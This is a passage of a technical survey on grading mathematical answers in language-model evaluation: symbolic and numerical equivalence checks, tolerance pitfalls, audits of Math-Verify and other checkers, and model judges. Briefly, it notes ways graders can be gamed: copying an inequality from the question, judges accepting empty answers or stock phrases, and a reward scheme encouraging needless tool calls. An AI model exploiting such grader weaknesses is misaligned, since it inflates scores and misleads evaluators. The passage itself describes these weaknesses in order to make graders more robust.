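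A result of zero is good evidence that the formulas are equal, but a result other than zero may only mean that the system did not find the right simplification. For *ASyMOB*, the researchers chose five complicated expressions that all equal 1, and SymPy failed to recognise two of them. One of the five is

$$\frac{\sinh\left(\log\left(Ax+\sqrt{A^2x^2+1}\right)\right)}{Ax}.$$

It equals 1 because the logarithm in it is the inverse of the function sinh, so the numerator is just $Ax$.

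Better software can recognise more of these cases but never all of them. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether it equals zero for all real $x$. The class contains all expressions built from $x$, the rational numbers, $\pi$ and $\log 2$ by addition, multiplication and composition with the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. The proof uses the fact that $\sin(\pi x)$ is zero exactly when $x$ is an integer. This lets one write an expression that is zero everywhere only if a given equation has no solution in integers, and no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

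The theorem concerns the whole class, so a program can still handle many of the expressions in it. For example, it can always compare two polynomials by expanding both and checking whether their coefficients match. If two functions in Richardson's class differ, a program with unlimited time will eventually detect the difference by trying rational values of $x$ at higher and higher precision. But no program can confirm equality in every case where two functions are equal.

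In practice, graders set a time limit. Dhanakshirur and colleagues allow five seconds for each symbolic check because some model outputs can make simplification run for a very long time. The limit should cover parsing too, because a system that calculates integers exactly might try to write out $9^{9^9}$, which has about 370 million digits. *Putnam-AXIOM* treats every timeout as a mismatch, so the same pair of answers could pass on a fast computer and fail on a busy one. Its grader is therefore not quite deterministic, although the paper describes it that way.

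*ERBench* compared the speed and accuracy of symbolic and numerical checks. It paired known physics formulas with equivalent versions, made by expanding or factoring, and with different versions, made by replacing one variable $x$ with $x+1$. Both methods classified every pair correctly, but the symbolic check took 2.55 seconds on average and the numerical one 0.03 seconds. For 10,000 comparisons, that is about seven hours for the symbolic check and five minutes for the numerical one. This was an easy test of accuracy, because replacing $x$ with $x+1$ usually changes a formula's values a lot. Real mistakes, such as a wrong sign on one branch, can be much harder to detect.

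*ERBench* also uses the two methods to bound the true score. The symbolic check misses some right answers and the numerical check accepts some wrong ones, so the paper takes their results as lower and upper bounds. Comparing the two results is a useful test of a grader, since a large gap would mean that many verdicts depend on the method. But the true score can fall outside these bounds, because numerical comparison can reject equal formulas, as shown above, and simplification can ignore a difference in domain. For example, simplification reduces $(x^2-1)/(x-1)$ to $x+1$, although the first formula is undefined at $x=1$.

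Some graders use another check when simplification fails. The grader in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), for example, takes a vote among three model judges.

### Units, sets, intervals and variable names

Answers that are not single formulas need their own rules. If normalisation deletes units, 5 cm matches 5 m. The simplest solution is for the question to name the unit and ask for the number alone. Otherwise, the grader must convert both answers to the same unit before comparing them. Percentages need similar care, since deleting the percent sign from 50% leaves 50 instead of 0.5.

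For a set, order and repetition do not matter. Suppose the key is $\{\sqrt2/2,\,-\sqrt2/2\}$ and the candidate gives $\{1/\sqrt2,\,\sqrt2/2\}$. Both list two entries, and each of the candidate's entries equals an element of the key, but the candidate has written the same number twice and missed $-\sqrt2/2$. The grader should first remove duplicates, using the numerical or symbolic comparison, and then match the remaining elements one to one. For an ordered list, such as the coordinates of a point, it compares the entries in order.

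For an interval, the grader compares the endpoints as numbers and the brackets exactly. The endpoints of $(-\infty,\,1/\sqrt2)$ and $(-\infty,\,\sqrt2/2]$ match, but only the second interval includes its upper endpoint, so the answers differ. The grader should merge adjoining intervals first, because $(0,1]\cup(1,2)$ is the same set as $(0,2)$. Since $(0,1)$ can mean an interval or a point, the key should record which type of answer the question expects.

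A grader may reject a correct answer when the candidate is free to choose variable names. The general solution of $y'=2y$ is $Ce^{2x}$, and a candidate who writes $Ae^{2x}$ is also correct, but the difference $(C-A)e^{2x}$ does not simplify to zero. The grader could try renaming the constant, as long as it does not rename variables that the question defines. It is easier to remove the choice by adding a condition to the question, such as $y(0)=3$, which makes $3e^{2x}$ the only answer.

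*CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025), a set of 50 research problems in condensed matter physics, fixes the names of symbols in advance. Each prompt lists and defines the variables, parameters and functions that the answer may contain, and tells the model not to introduce others. Problem writers could also run their reference answers through the parser before submitting a problem.

### Symbols that do not commute

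Some of these physics problems have answers in which the order of multiplication matters. In quantum mechanics, the operator $c^\dagger$ adds a particle to a given state and $c$ removes one. For electrons and other fermions, the two obey the rule

$$cc^\dagger+c^\dagger c=1.$$

It follows that $cc^\dagger$ and $1-c^\dagger c$ are the same operator.

Substituting ordinary numbers causes both false rejections and false acceptances here. With $c=2$ and $c^\dagger=3$, $cc^\dagger$ is 6 and $1-c^\dagger c$ is −5, so the grader would reject a right answer. It would also accept $c^\dagger c$ in place of $cc^\dagger$, since both products are 6, although the two operators are different.

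Pan and colleagues' parser uses SymPy symbols that do not commute. It applies the rule above to rewrite both answers in a standard order, such as normal ordering, in which every $c^\dagger$ stands to the left of every $c$. In the example, $cc^\dagger$ becomes $1-c^\dagger c$, and the two answers match. The problem's author specifies for the parser when an answer contains noncommuting operators, but the model does not receive this information. The parser still failed on a few problems, which people graded.

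### Checking single steps

The same methods can check equations inside a solution and catch some flawed reasoning that a final-answer check misses. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (*Catch It Where It Happens*, 2026) check a model's equations while the model is still writing. Their program splits a chain such as $a=b=c$ into $a=b$ and $b=c$, then compares the two sides of each equation numerically. Each check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time and has one of four outcomes.

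| Outcome | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | The two sides agree at the sampled values | The model continues |
| Fails | The two sides disagree | The program interrupts the model and points out the mistake |
| Not evaluable | The program cannot calculate the values | The model continues |
| Timeout | The check takes too long | The model continues |

The program first has to separate claims that two sides are always equal from other uses of the equals sign. An equation such as $x=\theta/A$ usually defines $x$, and $x^2+2x+1=0$ is a condition to solve. The program therefore skips equations with a single symbol on one side and those whose two sides contain different variables. These filters also exclude some real claims, such as the false statement $\sin^2x+\cos^2x=2$, because $x$ appears on only one side.

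Each check also tests one equation in isolation. If a solution calculates the area of a triangle with base 6 and height 4 as $6\times4=24$, the equation holds, so the program does not detect the missing factor of one half. The method can therefore find calculation errors, but it cannot establish that a solution is valid.

On 2,700 *ASyMOB* problems, these interruptions raised the accuracy of three models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points. Among answers in which the program found a failed equation, accuracy was 6 to 10 points higher than among comparable answers written without interruptions, and it hardly changed among the rest. This suggests that many of the failed equations were real mistakes, but it does not show how often the program flagged correct ones. Elimelech and colleagues based the step check on the numerical comparison that *ASyMOB* uses to grade final answers, so a weakness in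 that comparison could affect both the check and the grades.

Letting the model continue after an inconclusive check is sensible when the aim is to help it, but a grader has to be more careful about how it interprets an inconclusive result. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) uses SymPy to select solutions to school word problems for training. A solution must have the right final answer, and at least 80% of the arithmetic steps that the program can read must be correct. It must also pass two simpler tests, one for inconsistent values and one for impossible values, such as a negative number of people.

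The 80% threshold is quite lenient. In Zhang's example, a solution contains the step $9\times5=50$ but ends with the right answer, 45. If that is the only error, the solution fails when it has four steps (75% correct) but passes when it has five (80%). The tolerance for each step, however, is strict enough that the rounded result $10\div3=3.33$ counts as an error.

A solution passes this check automatically if the program finds no arithmetic it can read, for instance because the calculation is written in words ("five times three"). Zhang points out that this leads to missed errors, not wrongful rejections. It also makes the pass rate hard to interpret. For a model trained for five rounds on solutions selected only by their final answers, 20.9% of the solutions with right answers contained no readable arithmetic, and the check rejected 15.3%. The pass rate was 84.7%, but in about a quarter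 of those passes the program had checked nothing. Among solutions with at least one readable step, the pass rate was 80.7%.

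## How often rule-based checkers reject right answers, and why

A rule-based checker can wrongly reject a right answer because of a failure at any step (extraction, normalisation, parsing or comparison). Gupta and Joshi's survey includes two studies of real model outputs. In one, rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of right answers on average. In the other, 38.5% of the answers a checker rejected were right. These figures depend on someone deciding which answers are right, and they do not show which step failed. Xin's audit of September 2026 avoids both problems by testing checkers on rewritten answer keys.

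### How the audit works

Xin began with 4,990 reference answers, 2,990 of them from existing problem sets such as GSM8K and MATH. Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the collected answers, too few to test.

A program then applied 43 rewriting rules of three kinds. Rules that keep the answer's meaning, such as adding a full stop after `\frac{1}{2}` or writing 1/3 as 12/36, expose false negatives. Rules that change the meaning, such as adding 1 to an integer, expose false positives. The third kind makes changes that checkers may reasonably treat differently, such as adding a unit after the number or "The answer is" before it. Xin reports those results but does not count them as errors.

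Xin ran four checkers on the rewrites, producing 307,420 verdicts with a limit of five seconds for each. Two of the checkers are settings of Hugging Face's open-source library *Math-Verify*. One extracts answers written in LaTeX, and the other extracts only plain expressions such as 1/2. The third checker, a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, tidies both answers and compares the text. The fourth is a cascade that compares the text, then the numerical values, and finally the formulas with SymPy.

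Each checker's score covers only the forms within its stated scope. For example, the plain setting of Math-Verify is not penalized for failing to read LaTeX square roots. The last column of the table also counts the forms outside each checker's scope, using the rejection rates Xin reports for them.

| Checker | Rewrites within its scope | Share given a verdict | Share accepted | Share accepted of all 31,266 rewrites |
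|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 100% | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 100% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain | 22,953 | 100% | 53.8% | 41.7% |

All these rewrites are right answers, so a perfect checker would accept 100%. Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a spread on identical inputs, but the number of inputs differs between checkers. On identical inputs, the string normaliser and the cascade perform almost equally. The last column is more useful for a test with many sets, because a right answer outside a checker's scope still counts as wrong.

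The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Nearly half of those disagreements involve forms outside the plain setting's scope, so the figure exaggerates how unreliable the library is. But because the settings can disagree, "graded with Math-Verify" is not enough information to reproduce a score. Even "with default settings" may be ambiguous, because Xin calls LaTeX extraction alone the default, while Hugging Face's description of an earlier version gives both kinds of extraction as the default.

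### Full stops and spaces

Xin found that whitespace and punctuation caused most of the cases in which Math-Verify failed to accept a reference answer as equal to itself, with 93.0% in its LaTeX setting and 74.1% in its plain setting. Both settings accept `\frac{1}{2}` but reject the same fraction followed by a full stop or a new line. Earlier work estimated that a checker accepts about 94% of reference answers as equal to themselves, and attributed the remaining failures to LaTeX parsing.

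This is easy to fix. Accepting every rewrite of this kind would have raised the LaTeX setting's acceptance rate from 79.9% to 98.6%.

But the 93.0% also depends on which rewrites Xin chose to test. About half changed only whitespace or punctuation, and the LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of those. It rejected a similar share of the rewritten sets, 37.5%, but there were only 634 of them, so they account for 3.8% of its failures. On a test where most answers are sets, they would be the main source of failures. In real responses, the full stop also tends to be outside the box, where extraction discards it.

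The string normaliser does no calculation, so its weaknesses are different. It rejected 35.1% of the rewritten square roots and 25.4% of the rewrites involving fractions and decimals.

### Rejecting an answer and failing to judge it

The cascade graded 27,299 of the 31,266 rewrites (87.3%), all correctly. It failed to parse the other 3,967, so its false-negative rate is 12.7% if parse failures count as rejections and zero if they do not. It parsed none of the sets or unreduced fractions, which make up about two thirds of the failures.

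The string normaliser, by contrast, gives a verdict on every answer but sometimes rejects a right one. The two acceptance rates alone are not enough to tell that the other checker needs a new parser, while the string normaliser needs better rules for equivalence.

The cascade's numerical and symbolic steps contributed very little to its perfect record. On the rewrites that the cascade judged, the string normaliser gave the same verdict 99.6% of the time, so tidying the text was enough to match nearly all of them. The answers that most needed the numerical and symbolic steps were often ones the cascade could not parse.

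How the software reports errors also affects whether a failure appears as a rejection or as a missing verdict. According to Hugging Face's release notes, version 0.8.0 of Math-Verify added the `raise_on_error` option, which passes internal errors to the calling program. With the option off, a parsing failure can look like an ordinary rejection. If Xin left it off, the 100% coverage of the two Math-Verify settings may include some parsing failures, and the contrast with the cascade would be smaller than the table suggests.

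### Why 10,001 passes for 10,000

The cascade's 100% concerns right answers only. Its numerical step also accepts certain wrong ones, because it uses a relative tolerance of 1 in 10,000. It accepts a candidate answer $c$ for a reference answer $g$ when

$$\frac{|c-g|}{|g|}\le 10^{-4}.$$

With a relative tolerance of $1/10{,}000$, an answer that is off by one can pass or fail depending on the size of the key. If the key is 100, an answer of 101 fails because the relative difference is $1/100$, a hundred times the tolerance. If the key is 10,000, an answer of 10,001 passes because the relative difference is $1/10{,}000$.

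Xin's results match this arithmetic. Of the off-by-one answers it judged, the cascade rejected all 1,081 where the key was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 where the key was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

The overall false-positive rate of 16.0% is therefore of little use by itself. The error cannot occur on AIME, whose answers are integers from 0 to 999, but every off-by-one answer would pass on a test with seven-digit keys. If the key is 1,000,000, the cascade accepts 200 different wrong integers. *ASyMOB*'s tighter tolerance of 0.002% still accepts off-by-one answers once the key reaches 50,000.

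A fixed tolerance, such as the $10^{-6}$ that Dhanakshirur and colleagues use, catches off-by-one errors in numbers of ordinary size. But it accepts 0.0000002 when the key is 0.0000001, which is wrong by a factor of two. It also fails for very large integers in double-precision arithmetic, where $10^{16}+1$ rounds to $10^{16}$ before the comparison. The safest rule is to compare integers exactly and use tolerances only for decimals, with a relative tolerance where the values may be very small.

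### Three failures of SymPy-based checking

Rewriting rules produce fairly simple variants. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions, and found that checking with SymPy was fragile on these. They give three typical examples of right answers that the checker rejected. In the third, $A$ stands for the factor $2t^2/(1-t^2)$, which both answers contain.

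| Reference answer | Candidate answer | Step probably at fault |
|---|---|---|
| $f_{UV}(u,v)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{1+v^2}\mathrm{e}^{-\frac{u}{2}},\ u>0,\ v\in\mathbb{R}$ | $f_{UV}(u,v)=\frac{1}{2\pi(v^2+1)}e^{-u/2}$ for $u>0,\ v\in\mathbb{R}$ | Parsing |
| $-4n\mathrm{i}$ | $-4in$ | Parsing |
| The generating function is $A\prod_{n\ge1}\frac{1}{1-t^n}$ | $A\prod_{m=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{1-t^m}$ | Extraction, then algebra |

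In the first case, the material around the formula is a more likely cause of the failure than the order of the terms. That material includes the function name, the conditions on $u$ and $v$, and the upright $\mathrm{e}$, which a parser may treat as a variable instead of the number 2.718…. Aggarwal and colleagues point to the different order of the terms and call the case a failure of symbolic reasoning, but SymPy puts sums and products into a standard order, so $1+v^2$ and $v^2+1$ are the same expression once it has parsed them.

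In the second case, the order of $i$ and $n$ is also harmless. The problem is probably that one answer has an upright $\mathrm{i}$ and the other an italic $i$. If the parser treats the first as the imaginary unit and the second as a variable, the difference between the answers is $4n(\mathrm{i}-i)$, which does not simplify to zero.

In the third case, the reference answer includes the words "The generating function is", which extraction must remove or the question setter could delete from the key. The parser must then recognise that $n\ge1$ means the same range as $m=1$ to $\infty$. The remaining problem is algebraic. The letters $n$ and $m$ only number the factors, but a checker that does not rename them will treat the two products as different. Evaluating both products would resolve this, since each is about 0.0227 at $t=0.1$.

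So only one of the three cases clearly needs better algebra. These diagnoses are based on the formulas as printed, and confirming them would require checking the parser's output.

### From rewrites to real scores

Xin's audit did not test real model outputs or measure the effect on benchmark scores, so an acceptance rate of 79.9% does not mean that a model loses a fifth of its marks. The results also depend on the mix of reference answers. Without the 2,000 synthetic ones, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade overtakes the string normaliser, although Xin describes the order as unchanged.

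Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes regrading 3,751 models on 1,324 hard problems from MATH. The old grader looked for a fixed closing sentence that began "Final answer is" and could not read boxed answers. When Math-Verify replaced it, the average score rose by 4.66 points, or 61 problems.

The gains were very uneven. DeepSeek models usually put their answers in boxes, and their scores almost tripled. Because the error was systematic, it also changed rankings, and some models moved 200 places or more on the overall leaderboard.

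A higher score shows only that the new checker accepts more answers, and Hugging Face was assessing its own software. One of its examples lists 4 as Math-Verify's result for a box containing 41, which may be a misprint or a real extraction error. Most of the examples are convincing, though. One old grader returned nothing for $7/9$ because the closing sentence was missing, so it was clearly rejecting right answers.

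### Testing a checker before use

Anyone can repeat Xin's method on their own answer key with an ordinary processor.

1. Test the whole grader, with the version and settings that will produce the real scores. Put each test answer inside a complete response so that the test includes extraction. Keep the two answers in the right order, because Math-Verify is deliberately asymmetric. If the key is $1<x<2$, it accepts the interval $(1,2)$, but if the key is the interval, it rejects the inequality. Otherwise a model could score by copying an inequality from the question instead of solving it.

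2. Group the reference answers by type, such as integers, fractions, sets and formulas, and compare each answer with itself. Use as many of each type as possible. If 30 sets all pass, the true failure rate for sets could still be nearly 10%.

3. Rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. Add a full stop, a space or a new line, replace `\frac` with `\dfrac`, leave a fraction unreduced and change the order of a set. For each type, count acceptances, rejections and missing verdicts separately.

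4. Make wrong answers as well. Add 1 to every integer, including some above 10,000, drop an element from a set and change a bracket on an interval. Include hedged answers such as "2 or 3" and empty ones. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports 473 such tests of a model judge, with variants like zero-padding and trailing punctuation. The judge made only three errors, all of them acceptances of an empty answer.

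5. For every failure, print the extracted text and the parsed formula to find the step at fault. After each repair, run all the tests again, since a rule that fixes one form can damage another.

6. Read a sample of real rejections, because the rewrites cannot show how often each form occurs. Suppose a checker rejects 37.5% of right answers that are sets. If sets make up 2% of the right answers, this costs 0.75 points of recall, but if they make up 20%, it costs 7.5 points. Some rejections will turn out to be the key's fault.

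Stricter rules can catch more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. *Scientific Agents* (2026) describes a grader for biology questions whose standard rules rejected only 16 of 32 constructed wrong answers, which included negated labels and hedged guesses. With three stricter rules, it rejected 31 and still accepted 16 of 17 right answers. The right answer it rejected also failed under the standard rules, which read only the first number in an answer. The test was tiny, but it took little effort and revealed the weakness of the standard rules.

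Published scores should come with the checker's name, version, extraction settings and coverage. Xin also recommends naming the runtime, the supporting software that the parser needs, because Math-Verify behaves differently on different runtimes. In their reporting protocol, Gupta and Joshi ask researchers to name the evaluation grader and the training grader separately. Hugging Face advises different settings for the two, so Math-Verify may repair a malformed `\frac13` in a benchmark but reject it in training. A sufficient note might read: "Math-Verify 0.9.0 with ANTLR 4.13.2; LaTeX and plain extraction; five-second limit; verdicts on 1,962 of 2,000 answers, with the other 38 counted as wrong."

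## Language models as judges of final answers

Rule-based checkers reject some correct answers because they are written in a different form, a problem that *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) also found on several common problem sets. A language model can often recognize that these answers are equivalent, and it needs no parser. However, it may accept a wrong answer that a rule would reject, and its verdict on the same answer can change between runs.

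### What the judge receives and returns

Most judges receive the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, but one of the prompts in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) leaves out the question. A judge can compare 1/2 with 0.5 without the question, but may need it to determine whether $(0,1)$ is a point or an interval.

The judge's prompt in *StudyBench* (2026), a physics benchmark, includes the official solution and the student's full solution as well as the two final answers, but its instructions limit the verdict to the final answer.

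A judge given the full response can find the final answer itself, which avoids the extraction errors of a rule-based checker. But reading full responses takes a lot of compute. A boxed answer is usually a few dozen tokens (words or parts of words) at most, while the full responses in one set of test data, described below, average 4,553. Judging 10,000 of them would take about 46 million tokens of input.

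The full response can also mislead the judge. A lenient judge may give credit for a wrong final answer if the right value appears in the working. Under the prompt in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, a wrong final answer must be marked wrong even if the response contains a correct argument elsewhere.

The judge normally gives one of two verdicts, sometimes with a short justification. Zhai and colleagues added a third, "Uncertain", in their review of Humanity's Last Exam. They treated all the judge's verdicts as hints for the reviewers, so an uncertain one did no harm. A grader that produces scores needs a rule for handling uncertain verdicts.

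### Rules that the prompt must settle

An instruction to accept "equivalent" answers leaves several decisions to the judge, which may make them differently for different answers. The prompt should settle at least these:

| Matter | A workable rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Convert to the same unit; reject a missing unit unless the question names it | 50 cm matches 0.5 m, but 50 alone does not |
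| Rounding | State the number of significant figures, or require an exact answer | 0.707 matches $\sqrt2/2$ only if the question allows decimals |
| Order | Ignore it unless the question asks for an ordered list | $\{2,-2\}$ matches $\{-2,2\}$, but $(2,-2)$ does not match $(-2,2)$ |
| Several answers | Require every solution and no extra ones; reject alternatives | "2 or 3" fails if the key is 2 |
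| No answer | Reject | A blank, a refusal or "see above" fails |

Real prompts are not always this definite. The science prompt in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* accepts numbers that agree after rounding to one decimal place, and gives 6.69 and 6.7 as an example. That is reasonable for numbers of this size, but if the key is 0.12, the rule would also accept 0.08, which is a third too small, because both round to 0.1. Rounding to significant figures instead would avoid this problem.

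Zhai and colleagues' prompt only tells the judge to "consider" order when an answer has several parts. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) has a clearer rule, under which order doesn't matter unless the question specifies an ordered tuple or vector.

The prompt in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* requires the judge to reject answers with missing or extra solutions. It also includes the fact that a SymPy-based check has already marked the answer as incorrect. The judge does not need this information to compare two answers, and it could sway the verdict.

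A judge does not always follow even a clear rule. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, the judge, gpt-oss-20b, accepted three empty answers although its prompt included an instruction to reject placeholders and incomplete answers. All three were among the 60 empty answers to AIME and MATH problems, and it accepted none of the 40 empty answers to science questions. Empty answers can be common. In another part of the study, 358 of a model's 3,000 responses to science questions were empty. If 12% of responses were empty and the judge accepted 5% of them, the reported score would rise by 0.6 percentage points.

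A line of code can prevent this by marking an answer wrong, without calling the judge, if it is empty or contains only spaces. The study's own software does this. The same rule should cover answers that consist only of punctuation. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which single symbols or stock opening phrases replaced the answer. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these replacements and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. The rule must still let through the symbol ∅, since "the empty set" can be the right answer.

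### Prompted judges, trained judges and judges that run code

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model with grading instructions. Changing a rule only requires changing the prompt.

Trained judges are usually smaller models, fine-tuned on examples of right and wrong answers. The xVerify models have between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters and output only a verdict, so they take little compute to run. General-verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A trained judge learns what counts as equivalent from its training labels, and a new instruction, such as one about rounding, may not override what it has learned.

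Both kinds of judge can make arithmetic mistakes. Suppose the key is $\binom{40}{20}$ and the candidate answer is 137,846,528,280. The correct value is 137,846,528,820, so the candidate answer has two digits swapped. To notice this, a judge that works only in text has to calculate a twelve-digit number correctly, while a line of Python calculates it exactly.

In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) trained a judge with 4 billion parameters to use tools when checking final answers. For each answer, the judge first decides whether a tool is needed. If so, it writes Python code or calls a unit converter. A separate program runs the request, and the judge receives the result before giving its verdict. The model was trained first on examples of successful tool use, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

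On a set of 1,000 hard comparisons from several subjects, it reached 91.9% accuracy. The model it started from reached 84.1% and OpenAI's o3 88.7%. It was also quicker to reach a verdict, as the average output over three test sets shows:

| Judge | Accuracy on the hard set | Average output per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CoSineVerifier with tools, 4B | 91.9% | 95 tokens |
| Its starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 84.1% | 870 tokens |
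| o3 | 88.7% | 207 tokens |
| xVerify-8B | 83.3% | 1 token |

For 10,000 verdicts, the tool-using judge would write about 1 million tokens, and the model it was fine-tuned from would write nearly 9 million. The gain in accuracy comes from fine-tuning and tools together. Feng and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter judge without tools, which reached 85.4%, but it started from a different model and was trained differently, so comparing the two judges does not isolate the effect of the tools.

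A judge that runs code can still give a wrong verdict. Before reinforcement learning, 76.9% of the verdicts that involved a tool were right, and afterwards 90.0% were. The remaining errors may partly reflect harder cases, but the judge also writes the code, so it can copy a formula wrongly or choose the wrong tolerance.

The reward scheme also encourages the judge to make unnecessary tool calls, even when comparing 4 with 4, because a correct verdict earns 1.5 points with a tool and 1 without.

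The case for calculation tools is slightly weaker than Feng and colleagues suggest. They collected 63,374 comparisons on which three model judges did not agree unanimously over repeated attempts, and sorted them by type of error. The largest group, at 25%, was "calculation inaccuracy", which they took as evidence that judges calculate badly. But their definitions mostly describe faults in the candidate answers, such as a wrong numerical value or a truncated response, and judges can disagree about an answer with a wrong value without having miscalculated.

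### Low error rates on short answers

In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) used GPT-5 to grade answers to questions from South Korea's college entrance examination. They gave the judge each full response without identifying the model that wrote it. They tested the judge on the 227 questions with integer answers, where exact matching should be reliable once a program has found the final answer.

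The program found an answer in 70,431 of 95,072 responses and agreed with the judge on 99.31% of those answers. The judge accepted the answer in 351 of the 483 disagreements, and the program accepted it in the other 132.

Park and colleagues conclude that the judge has no systematic tendency to accept or reject, although one kind of disagreement was nearly three times as common as the other. The program's extraction is a likely explanation:

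| How the program found the answer | Responses | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| In a box, or as the whole response | 44,982 | 20 (0.04%) |
| In a likely phrase or on the last line | 25,449 | 463 (1.8%) |

When the two methods disagreed, the program had typically picked up a number from the middle of a long derivation, while the judge had read the stated final answer. Such errors would lead the program to reject many right answers and make the judge look lenient. When the final answer was a clearly marked integer, the two methods almost never disagreed.

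This is good evidence that GPT-5 can find and compare integers. It does not cover the other 112 questions, whose answers include fractions and formulas and were the reason for using a judge. It also leaves out the quarter of responses in which the program found no answer.

Luong and colleagues tested their judge, AnswerAutoGrader, on a wider range of answers. It is Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted to extract the final answer and compare it with the key. They compared its grades with experts' grades on 800 responses that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 wrote to the IMO-AnswerBench problems.

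| | Experts: right | Experts: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 517 | 1 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 274 |

The judge rejected 1.5% of right answers and accepted 0.4% of wrong ones, so most of its errors were too strict. It would give the 800 responses an overall score of 64.8%, against 65.6% from the experts. The sample had only 275 wrong answers, so the true rate of accepting wrong answers could be as high as about 2%. Gemini graded some of its own answers, but it accepted only one wrong answer in total, so there is no sign that it favoured its own much. Grading against an answer key reduces the risk of the shared mistakes that Lu and colleagues found when models checked solutions.

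### Higher error rates elsewhere

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested trained and prompted judges on university and competition questions. (Feng and colleagues used a different benchmark with the same name.) One model, QwQ-32B, answered all the questions. Two annotators labelled each answer and a third person reviewed the labels.

The table shows the mathematics results for judges that saw the full response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens. Li and colleagues report accuracy and recall. Their percentages fit a set of 999 answers, 362 of them right, so the false-positive rates can be calculated too. For example, xVerify-8B's accuracy of 81.6% means it made 184 errors, and its recall of 55.8% means 160 of these were right answers it rejected. The other 24 were wrong answers it accepted, which gives a false-positive rate of 3.8% across the 637 wrong answers.

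| Judge | Type | Accuracy | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | Trained | 81.6% | 44.2% | 3.8% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Trained | 76.2% | 18.8% | 26.7% |
| general-verifier | Trained | 68.8% | 11.9% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Prompted | 85.4% | 19.9% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Prompted | 74.7% | 29.3% | 23.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that trained judges are strict and general-purpose ones more inclusive. The xVerify models fit that description, but general-verifier is a trained judge and accepted the largest share of wrong answers in this table. Its accuracy is also not much higher than the 63.8% that a grader would get by rejecting every answer. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made fewer errors of both kinds than the 32-billion-parameter one, so size doesn't reliably predict performance either.

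The recall figures, and the last two columns that depend on them, may be unreliable. The recall figures for the smallest and largest xVerify models appear to be swapped between two of the published tables. Another judge, Qwen2.5-7B, had almost the same accuracy under a short and a long output limit, but its recall was 92.0% under one and 47.5% under the other. This difference in recall is strange because the model gives its verdict directly in both cases.

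Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) also measured high error rates for a model judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

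Errors of this size can hide real differences between models. Suppose one model gets 60% of the problems right and another 50%:

| | Better model | Weaker model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 60.0% | 50.0% | 10.0 points |
| Score from the rules | 53.8% | 44.8% | 9.0 points |
| Score from the model judge | 63.7% | 58.7% | 5.0 points |

The judge's scores for the better model look closer to the truth, but only because its two kinds of error partly cancel out.

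### Why the figures differ so much

Answer type explains some of the difference. Integers are easy to compare, and those in *KCSAT-ML* were easier to grade than the varied answers in Li and colleagues' set. But the answers in MATH-500 are not obviously harder to compare than those in IMO-AnswerBench, where the judge made very few errors.

The choice of judge probably matters more. Li and colleagues gave every judge the same answers and the same prompt, yet the false-positive rate ranged from about 4% to 42%. That range is wider than the gap between Luong and colleagues' result and Cai and colleagues' result. Cai and colleagues describe the judge in their training system as "lightweight", so their error rates may be more typical of small models than of model judges in general. The rule-based figures, by contrast, are close to those from other studies. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of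 at least 99% for such checkers in mathematics.

The same prompt can help one judge and hurt another. Li and colleagues gave every judge the xVerify prompt, which makes the comparison uniform but may favour the xVerify models. General-verifier might do better with the prompt it was trained with.

Errors in the labels also count as errors by the judge. Luong and colleagues used labels from experts, while Park and colleagues used labels from a program that was often at fault when it and the judge disagreed. Li and colleagues' annotators had agreement scores of 0.88 to 0.92, so some labels were probably debatable even after review. A difference of one point between two good judges therefore means very little.

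A published error rate is a poor guide to a new test unless the judge, the prompt and the kind of answer are all similar. A developer who wants to use a small judge should first run it on labeled answers from that test, including some near misses, and count how often it accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones.

### Settings to fix and record

To identify a judge, the record should give the model's dated version, the full prompt, and whether the judge saw the whole response or only the extracted answer. Park and colleagues give a dated version, GPT-5-2025-08-07. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* calls one of its proof checkers "opus", an undated name that may refer to a different model a few months later.

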